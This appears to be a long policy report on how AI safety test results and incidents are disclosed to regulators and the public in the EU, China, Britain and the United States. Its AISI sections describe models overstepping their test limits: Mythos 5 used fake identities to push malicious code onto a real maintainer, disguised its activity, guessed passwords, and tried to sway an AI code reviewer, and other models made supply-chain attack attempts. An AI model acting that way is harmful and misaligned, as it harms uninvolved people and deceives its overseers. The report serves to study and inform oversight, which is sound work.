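Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those that companies have sent it, without giving a reason. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection or investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

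The AI Act does not exempt Model Reports by name from the EU's regulation on public access to documents, whereas SB 53 expressly exempts internal-use summaries from California's public-records law. The Commission would have to reconcile the right of access with Article 78, the Act's confidentiality provision. Some court decisions on other kinds of documents favor disclosure, while others favor confidentiality. The EU's courts have allowed the Commission to presume that its files in cartel cases are confidential without examining each document. If they extended this presumption to Model Reports, applicants would have difficulty obtaining them.

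A court decision about medicines is more encouraging for people who want access to Model Reports. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report against the company's wishes, because the company had not shown specifically how release would harm it. A Model Report is similar in that a company tests its own product and gives the results to a public body. But a clinical study report is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon or steal a model, so the public-security exception would matter much more for a Model Report.

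An applicant would probably not get a complete Model Report, because the security measures, development plans and any test material on weapons easily fit the exceptions. The applicant would have a better chance of getting specific parts, such as the names of outside evaluators, the dates of updates or the scores on tests the company had already described in public.

No published request for a Model Report is known, so this remains a prediction. Requests for related documents suggest that an applicant would face a long wait. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes one such case in *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024). In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission's trade department for its correspondence about the proposed AI Act. The Commission missed its deadlines and first decided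 in August. Of the 14 documents it found, it released three in full and seven with only personal data removed, withheld parts of two more, and refused two completely. The Commission settled the dispute in November 2024, 19 months after the request.

Other applicants have used AsktheEU, a website that publishes requests and replies. One asked the AI Office for the names of the researchers who had helped draft the Code. Another, Schmalenberger, in *AI Literacy documents*, asked for the Commission's AI training materials for its own staff, and contested a refusal based on the work needed to redact them. The European Parliament's *Report on public access to documents* notes that there is no penalty for missing the 15-working-day deadline, so delay has few consequences for the Commission.

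### Signatories, dialogues and formal requests

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is the most prominent company that did not sign.

A company outside the Code has the same legal duties but does not have to write a Model Report. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, such companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. What the office knows about Meta's tests may therefore depend on what it asks. The office may also receive less information about some older models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market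 before August 2025.

The AI Office prefers talking with developers to making formal demands. In 2025, the European Commission began discussions with developers that it calls "technical compliance dialogues". Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as its first tool of choice for assessing whether companies comply. The Commission expected to continue and perhaps intensify these dialogues after August 2026, using its enforcement powers where the dialogues were not enough. The document does not name the companies or describe what officials learned.

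Before August 2026, officials could not compel a company to cooperate, and two developers that had signed the same Code gave the AI Office different levels of access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had also talked to the AI Office about Mythos, which it had not released to the general public, but the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told lawmakers that the talks had not led to access.

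Mätzler reports that the first formal requests, on 24 August, included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the companies, but said some had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

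More came out over the next two months, mostly because journalists asked. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. That month, the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

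On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation into AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing that article, says the AI Office sent both companies requests because it judged the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Virkkunen again mentioned security, outside evaluation and monitoring, so these may be the August requests. The Commission appears not to have published the companies' answers, any Model Report or any findings about a particular model.

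### The two reports compared

The table compares what a Code signatory must give the AI Office with what SB 53 requires a large developer to publish. Many companies publish more than SB 53 requires.

| Item | AI Office, through the Model Report | Public, through an SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and any other systemic risk the company identifies | Catastrophic risks, as SB 53 defines them |
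| Reasons for accepting the risk | Detailed justification, safety margins and what would overturn it | No separate item; a summary of the risk assessments |
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk | Summary of the assessments' results |
| Test methods | Tasks, scoring, human comparisons and how testers drew out the model's abilities | Not required |
| Transcripts | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation; more on request | Not required |
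| Outside evaluators | Available reports, within confidentiality obligations; their access; why the company chose them or used none | Extent of their involvement |
| Safeguards | Every safety measure and its limitations | Summary of other steps taken under the framework |
| Security | Intended level of protection and all measures | Not required here; the framework describes the approach |
| Design and training | High-level description, model versions and system prompt | Languages and kinds of output only |
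| Future plans | Development plans for the next six months | Not required |
| Timing | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Before or at deployment |
| Updates | When the justification weakens, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A new report for a new or substantially modified model |

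## What do China's public filing lists show, and what stays with the authorities?

In China, a company must submit its own safety assessment and test questions to the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public. A public list names the services that have completed this process and the companies behind them, but it contains no test results.

In practice, the duty to file covers almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026 and another 955 products had gone through a lighter registration.

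### Three procedures

The oldest procedure, the algorithm registry, began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. Within ten working days of launch, the company must report online its name, the service's form and field of application, and the type of algorithm. It also submits an assessment of the algorithm and the text it proposes to make public. In January 2023, rules on synthetic text, images and voices extended the registry. These rules require companies that supply the technology to register, as well as those that offer the service (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). Baidu therefore has one entry for the consumer version of its Ernie model and another for the version it sells to businesses.

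The generative AI service filing is newer and more demanding. The 2023 measures only require companies to assess their services' safety and to file under the older algorithm rules. But *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a Bit Wise article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, found that officials had built a second procedure alongside the registry. The company submits its safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. One of the lawyers said that the practice had started first and formal law might follow.

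The third procedure, registration, is for products that directly use a model someone else has already filed. A bank whose customer-service assistant runs on another company's chatbot would register with the provincial branch and receive a launch number instead of a filing number. The regulator's announcement does not list the documents the bank must submit. Both filed and registered products must display the model's name and the filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

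### What one entry shows

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* collects the published records from both the algorithm registry and the generative AI lists. The records list a number, an approval date, the product name, the company and the province. Some also include a very short description, the intended users (businesses or consumers), and the app or website that contains the product.

One entry, numbered Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, is for a mathematics model from the education company TAL. The number gives the place, the model's name and what appears to be the date, 16 October 2023. The entry does not show how capable MathGPT was, which version the officials examined, which risks TAL found, how many test questions TAL asked or how many the model got wrong.

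DeepSeek is also on the regulator's list, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Qian found in *China's AI Landscape* that the lists track families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both come under a single "DeepSeek" entry made when the company first filed. The list therefore does not show whether officials examined R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, before its release. It also does not show whether companies repeated their own assessments after important updates, as they are supposed to.

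The national list comes out roughly every two months. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records main batches in March, May, July and September 2026, and the next batch followed on 20 November. Provincial branches publish their own lists more often. Shanghai's list had reached 211 services by 3 August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

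### What the assessment measures

In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which sets out what a company has to test. The company first compiles at least 10,000 keywords and three banks of questions. The first bank has at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out unacceptable content, the second at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the third at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

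The company then draws random samples and compares the results with fixed pass marks. In the table below, a classifier is a program that sorts text into categories such as acceptable and unacceptable.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with keywords and classifiers | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
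| The model's answers, checked once by people, once with keywords and once with classifiers | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% acceptable each time |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the country's image, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, or violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as medicine. Testers judge the model's output before any filter in the finished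 product changes it.

The pass marks are averages across all the risks, so a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. Suppose a company writes the minimum of 50 questions about promoting terrorism or extremism for a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. If the model answered all 25 unacceptably and made no other mistakes, it would score 97.5 per cent, well above the 90 per cent required. The refusal test is only slightly stricter. A sample of 300 from a bank of 500 with the minimum of 20 terrorism questions would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would have a refusal rate of 96 per cent and would usually pass.

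Officials should be able to notice such a weakness because they receive more than the averages. For every provision on data, models and safeguards, the company must record whether it conforms and attach evidence. If it falls short, it must explain why and describe either an equally effective alternative or its plan for complying. The company can hire an outside agency to do the assessment or do it itself, in which case its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal review must sign the report.

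A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has since replaced the committee's document as the main reference. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the 31 risks and the pass marks. The question banks must now cover every language and medium the service supports, and people must check 4,000 training items for each medium instead of 4,000 in all. Companies must also regularly inspect their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies and how quickly they update their models.

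Like the 2024 document, the standard requires some disclosure to users. A company must tell them who the service is for and what its limitations are, and summarize the models and algorithms it uses. It does not have to tell them the model's test results.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The 2024 requirements do mention the dangers that concern American and European legislators. Under them, companies should pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this passage is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. There is no question bank, sample size or pass mark for any of these dangers. The 2025 standard dropped that chapter of general provisions, and its list of 31 risks has no separate entry for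 weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Some of the 31 risks overlap with these dangers. A tester could classify bomb-making instructions as a threat to national security, or as content that other laws prohibit. But the test measures what the model will write, which may be very different from what it is able to do. The imagined model that beat practising virologists could get a perfect score by refusing every question about dangerous viruses. The assessment would record the refusals, but it would not require testers to compare the model with virologists or check whether a determined user could get the answers anyway.

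A company may have run such tests, and officials may ask to see them, but the published requirements don't oblige the company to include them. The unpublished record may therefore contain little about the risks that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice were written to address. It probably still contains much other material, such as the blocked keywords and the evidence on training data.

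The filing system spread to new kinds of product in 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reported in July that rules on AI services that imitate human companions had taken effect and that the regulator had announced seven filed services running on mobile phones. China still had no general AI law, but its main economic planning agency said it would speed up work on one.

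### What officials do with a filing

Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise in 2024. They agreed on the main steps. The company creates test accounts for provincial officials, who try the model before launch. If the officials dislike its answers, the company retrains it and they test it again, possibly several times. Some of the lawyers said the regulator had hired outside agencies to do the testing, but could not name them. Others disagreed about whether provincial branches test models themselves or only forward the documents to Beijing. The regulator has not explained what its testers look for, although everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content control to be the main priority.

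Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The test accounts and repeated retraining support Sheehan's finding, at least for public chatbots in 2024. Officials could also use the test accounts to observe a model's behaviour directly, which a written report cannot fully convey.

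It is unclear whether the authorities still examine models as closely. One lawyer said in 2024 that the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a full review only for riskier models. That August, when 190 models had completed filing, the regulator's head promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 446 new filings in 2025. There were 133 in September and October 2026 alone, more than two a day. The regulator may have hired more testers, or it may be spending less time on each model.

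Outsiders cannot calculate how many models fail, because the government publishes only successful filings and an unsuccessful applicant can revise its model and try again. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. That estimate does not give a failure rate, because 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

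### What outsiders have learned from the lists

Each entry contains little information, but together they are useful. Trivium compiled 3,739 entries up to April 2025: 3,234 from the algorithm registry's section on synthetic content and 505 from the generative AI lists. The regulator counted 346 filed services at the end of March, so the other 159 of the 505 were presumably registered products built on filed models. About 22 per cent of the 3,739 entries belonged to organisations with ties to the state, and 0.5 per cent to foreign companies. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three, which is a good reason not to treat the number of entries as a measure of technical strength.

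Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and concluded that private companies, not the state, were driving development. Five provinces and cities accounted for more than 80 per cent of the models. Local subsidies explain part of the total. Dozens of cities pay companies for completing a filing, and some entries may exist mainly because of these payments. One district of Shanghai raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025.

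Analysts disagree about how open the system is. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* calls it the world's only comprehensive public registry of generative AI tools, and Trivium was similarly impressed. Qian also says the records give an unprecedented view of the industry, but stresses that they leave out a lot, including models that companies use internally, military research and Chinese companies' operations abroad. The filing system therefore doesn't give the authorities regular summaries of internal use like those California receives.

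China's public filing lists are better than anything in Europe for finding out which AI products exist and who runs them. They are almost useless for judging whether a model is dangerous, because none of the 2,200 entries contains test results, which a system card from an American developer normally includes.

### What Chinese developers publish by choice

Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish far more about their models than the filing lists contain. They release technical papers and, for many models, the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and test it for dangerous abilities without asking the company or the regulator. Western companies rarely release the weights of their best models.

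The papers explain how the developers built their models and how well they perform, but usually say less about severe risks. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the supplementary material included safety tests, mostly of whether the model would produce harmful content. Disclosure about training is also incomplete. DeepSeek has written that it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, gave the company a zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data.

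Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu AI joined the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments organised by a domestic industry alliance. They promised to test their models for safety problems and to be more transparent about how they manage those problems. Neither set of commitments requires a company to publish a particular test result.

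The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western framework and system card comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models. The laboratory also published a report that applied the framework to models from Chinese and American companies. It tested them in seven areas:

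- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research without human control;
- deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

For each area, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which developers should suspend development or deployment. None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed the one for deception or self-replication. In biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and wrote that they would need more detailed tests to be sure.

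## Who sees the results when governments test models by agreement, as in Britain?

When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a frontier model, the developer and parts of the British government learn the results. The public learns only what AISI or the developer chooses to publish. No British statute requires a company to let AISI test a model or to hand over its own findings. Federal testing in the United States also began by agreement, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

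### What the British agreements say

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published memorandums of understanding with several developers. Most of their text covers subjects other than testing, such as data centres, schools and scientific research. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides will collaborate to improve understanding of models' capabilities and security risks, and this work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI does not promise to submit any particular model.

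Google DeepMind promised somewhat more. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) runs for 36 months and gives AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It doesn't define "priority" or specify whether access starts before release or whether it covers models that Google uses only internally. Neither memorandum is legally binding, so either company could stop cooperating without breaking the law.

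Neither document has a clause on the confidentiality of test results or on who may publish them. The Google memorandum's only rules on information concern data privacy. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a second agreement with the company, for research. That agreement provides for shared data and joint publications, but research on its first topics, the monitoring of models' written reasoning and the effects of AI on the economy, would not show whether the latest Gemini model is dangerous.

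### Who decides what AISI publishes

The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued in 2023 that governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". AISI's later policy, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, is more guarded. AISI says it will publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests.

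The selection therefore seems to be up to AISI. But the exception for proprietary information gives a developer an obvious reason to object, and the published documents do not explain who settles a disagreement. AISI also has a practical reason to avoid disagreements, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to submit its next model.

Anyone can ask for the rest under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers AISI as part of a government department. The act exempts information that a company gave the department in confidence. That exemption applies less easily to a score that AISI produced itself, but officials could still refuse to release the score for reasons of national security or commercial harm if they judged that secrecy better served the public interest.

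### Where a result can end up

UK AISI names the model in some of its reports, such as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which covers an OpenAI model that AISI tested before its public release. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code in 32 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 7 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published the report on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model came out, so early customers didn't have this finding when they decided whether to use the model.

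Other reports that name the model measure its ability. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, AISI reported in May 2026 that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) names the Claude models that AISI tested for sabotage of safety research, including one it had access to before release.

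AISI also reports pooled results from many models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the first such report as an overview of two years of testing. One headline finding, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was that the length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The charts in the UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* arrange results by model release date. They are good evidence about the pace of progress, but a customer can't use them to choose between two models without guessing from the dates which model is which.

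Developers sometimes describe AISI's findings publicly in a system card or blog post. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short notice that refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of joint work on safeguards. The companies had given AISI non-public tools and details for this work. In its September 2025 account, OpenAI credits AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its own protections against biological misuse, but readers could not see the reports.

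The remaining findings stay with the companies and officials. According to the government's factsheet, AISI uses its results in its daily dealings with developers, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Outsiders rarely know what is withheld, but an announcement about a test in July 2026 gives some idea. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* names two of the seven, which account for 78 runs, and describes their misconduct in detail. It does not name the other five or state how many times any model solved the challenge, which the test was meant to measure.

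### What Mythos 5 did in July, and who saw the records

The misconduct in that test led to AISI's most detailed public account of a single model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

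Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The model created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainers refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In all, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

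AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after it discovered the problem. It accepted part of the blame because its monitoring was not designed to watch such a test in real time, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 attacked a forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with the faulty instructions. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

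In August, AISI could not yet tell whether the model had known that its targets were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as looking forward to learning more with AISI while it conducted its own investigation. AISI announced its findings on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The full study is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

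The researchers returned to the moment before the model submitted its code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on with simulated tools. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four edits that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it attacked in every sample when they let it carry on, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

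Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad inferences. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated, the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for a motive is indirect, because it comes largely from the model's written reasoning and they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained it.

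They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to test whether what happened in July was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
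| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

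A reader who saw only the percentages would rank GPT-5.5 with Opus 5.5, although GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected that their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of samples. GPT-6 Astra's result has the opposite problem. The model usually stated that its tools were returning invented results, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

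Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. The company confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and described eight runs besides the most serious one. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of those eight runs, and in five it tried to plant instructions that would sway an AI code reviewer. Anthropic and AISI agreed that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the models had simply recognised the test. Readers could compare the two interpretations because both were public.

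AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed. AISI also arranged to share the transcripts with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an independent review, which matters because AISI was partly investigating its own mistakes. The public received short excerpts, with names and some technical details replaced by placeholders.

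Even so, the public learned far more about this test than SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish, including the method, the comparison with other models, and samples of the model's reasoning. AISI and Anthropic chose to disclose these details, though the same arrangements would have let them publish only a paragraph.

### When a company stays away or publishes late

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, and that only US organisations had access to the model. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners,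 including Anthropic", and did not criticise the company.

AISI eventually got access, since Mythos 5.1 is one of the eight models in its later study. But a test after release can't influence the decision to release. Anthropic's explanation also suggests that Britain's access may depend on the US government as well as the developer. If so, a firmer British agreement with Anthropic would only partly solve the problem.

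In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish detailed safety information until more than a month later. Google said that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had been rigorously checked, including by AISI. It also confirmed that AISI had received the model only after its release.

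Google said it published the documentation later because the March version was experimental. But the public could already use that version, so any danger would have been as real as in a finished product. The Seoul text set no deadline for companies to publish their results, and no official was responsible for deciding who was right. Under SB 53, a large developer that made a new frontier model available in the same way would have to publish its report by the day it did so.

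### Testing by agreement in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on agreements. NIST announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They provided for access to major new models before and after release. As in Britain, the developers sometimes report the results. OpenAI disclosed in a September 2025 post that CAISI had found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent's computer session that worked about half the time, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw within one business day.

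CAISI has been more forthcoming about Chinese models. It could test DeepSeek's downloadable models without the company's consent, and it had no relationship with the company to protect. Its public evaluation, released in September 2025, named the models and gave numbers. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested for comparison. The evaluation is useful to anyone thinking of using DeepSeek. It also suited CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited it as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. It is unclear whether CAISI would publish an equally unflattering comparison of two American companies.

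### The June 2026 framework and the withdrawal of two models

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

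The public got only a brief reason. Jones reports that the department had raised concerns that people could bypass the models' guardrails, the built-in safeguards against misuse. Nearly every model's safeguards fail against some attack, so to judge whether these two models were unusually dangerous, an outsider would need to know how often the bypass worked, how much skill it took, what the models did afterwards, and whether rival models had the same flaw. Jones's account includes none of these details, nor any test result that explains why the government later restored access.

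A full description of the bypass might have helped attackers while the models were still in use. That is a weaker reason to withhold a success rate or a comparison with other models, and it becomes much weaker after a fix. Anthropic's customers had a direct interest in the evidence because they lost access for nearly three weeks.

The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. The public therefore can't readily find out which models the government has tested under it or what standard a model has to meet. Britain also discloses the results of its voluntary testing selectively, but AISI publishes its general policy and DSIT publishes the text of some agreements.

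### What British ministers and MPs propose

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact. According to the prime minister's office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

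The announcement leaves most of the disclosure question open. A duty to disclose risks could mean publishing test results, sending them privately to a regulator, or exchanging them between governments, and each would give very different people access to them. Independent checks could mean more work for AISI or a market in private auditors. A compact among governments would need national laws to bind companies.

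Britain does not appear close to passing such a law. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles first. Until Parliament acts, AISI has no legal power to make Anthropic share the next Mythos model or the results of the company's own tests on it.

The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel sponsored, would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. According to Jones, it would also require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors. Officials would then need to know what developers' most capable models can do, including models still in training, but Jones mentions no duty to tell the public. Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without the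 government's support.

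## How fast must incidents be reported, and who is told?

A frontier developer that discovers a reportable incident has 15 days to tell California. From 1 January 2027 it will have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has between two and 15 days to tell the AI Office, depending on the harm. But the American states define a reportable incident so narrowly that California officials concluded OpenAI did not have to report a July 2026 incident in which its models broke into another company.

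### The deadlines

The table draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the Illinois General Assembly's act, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code. The Chinese limits come from the Cyberspace Administration's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

| Rules | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
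|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
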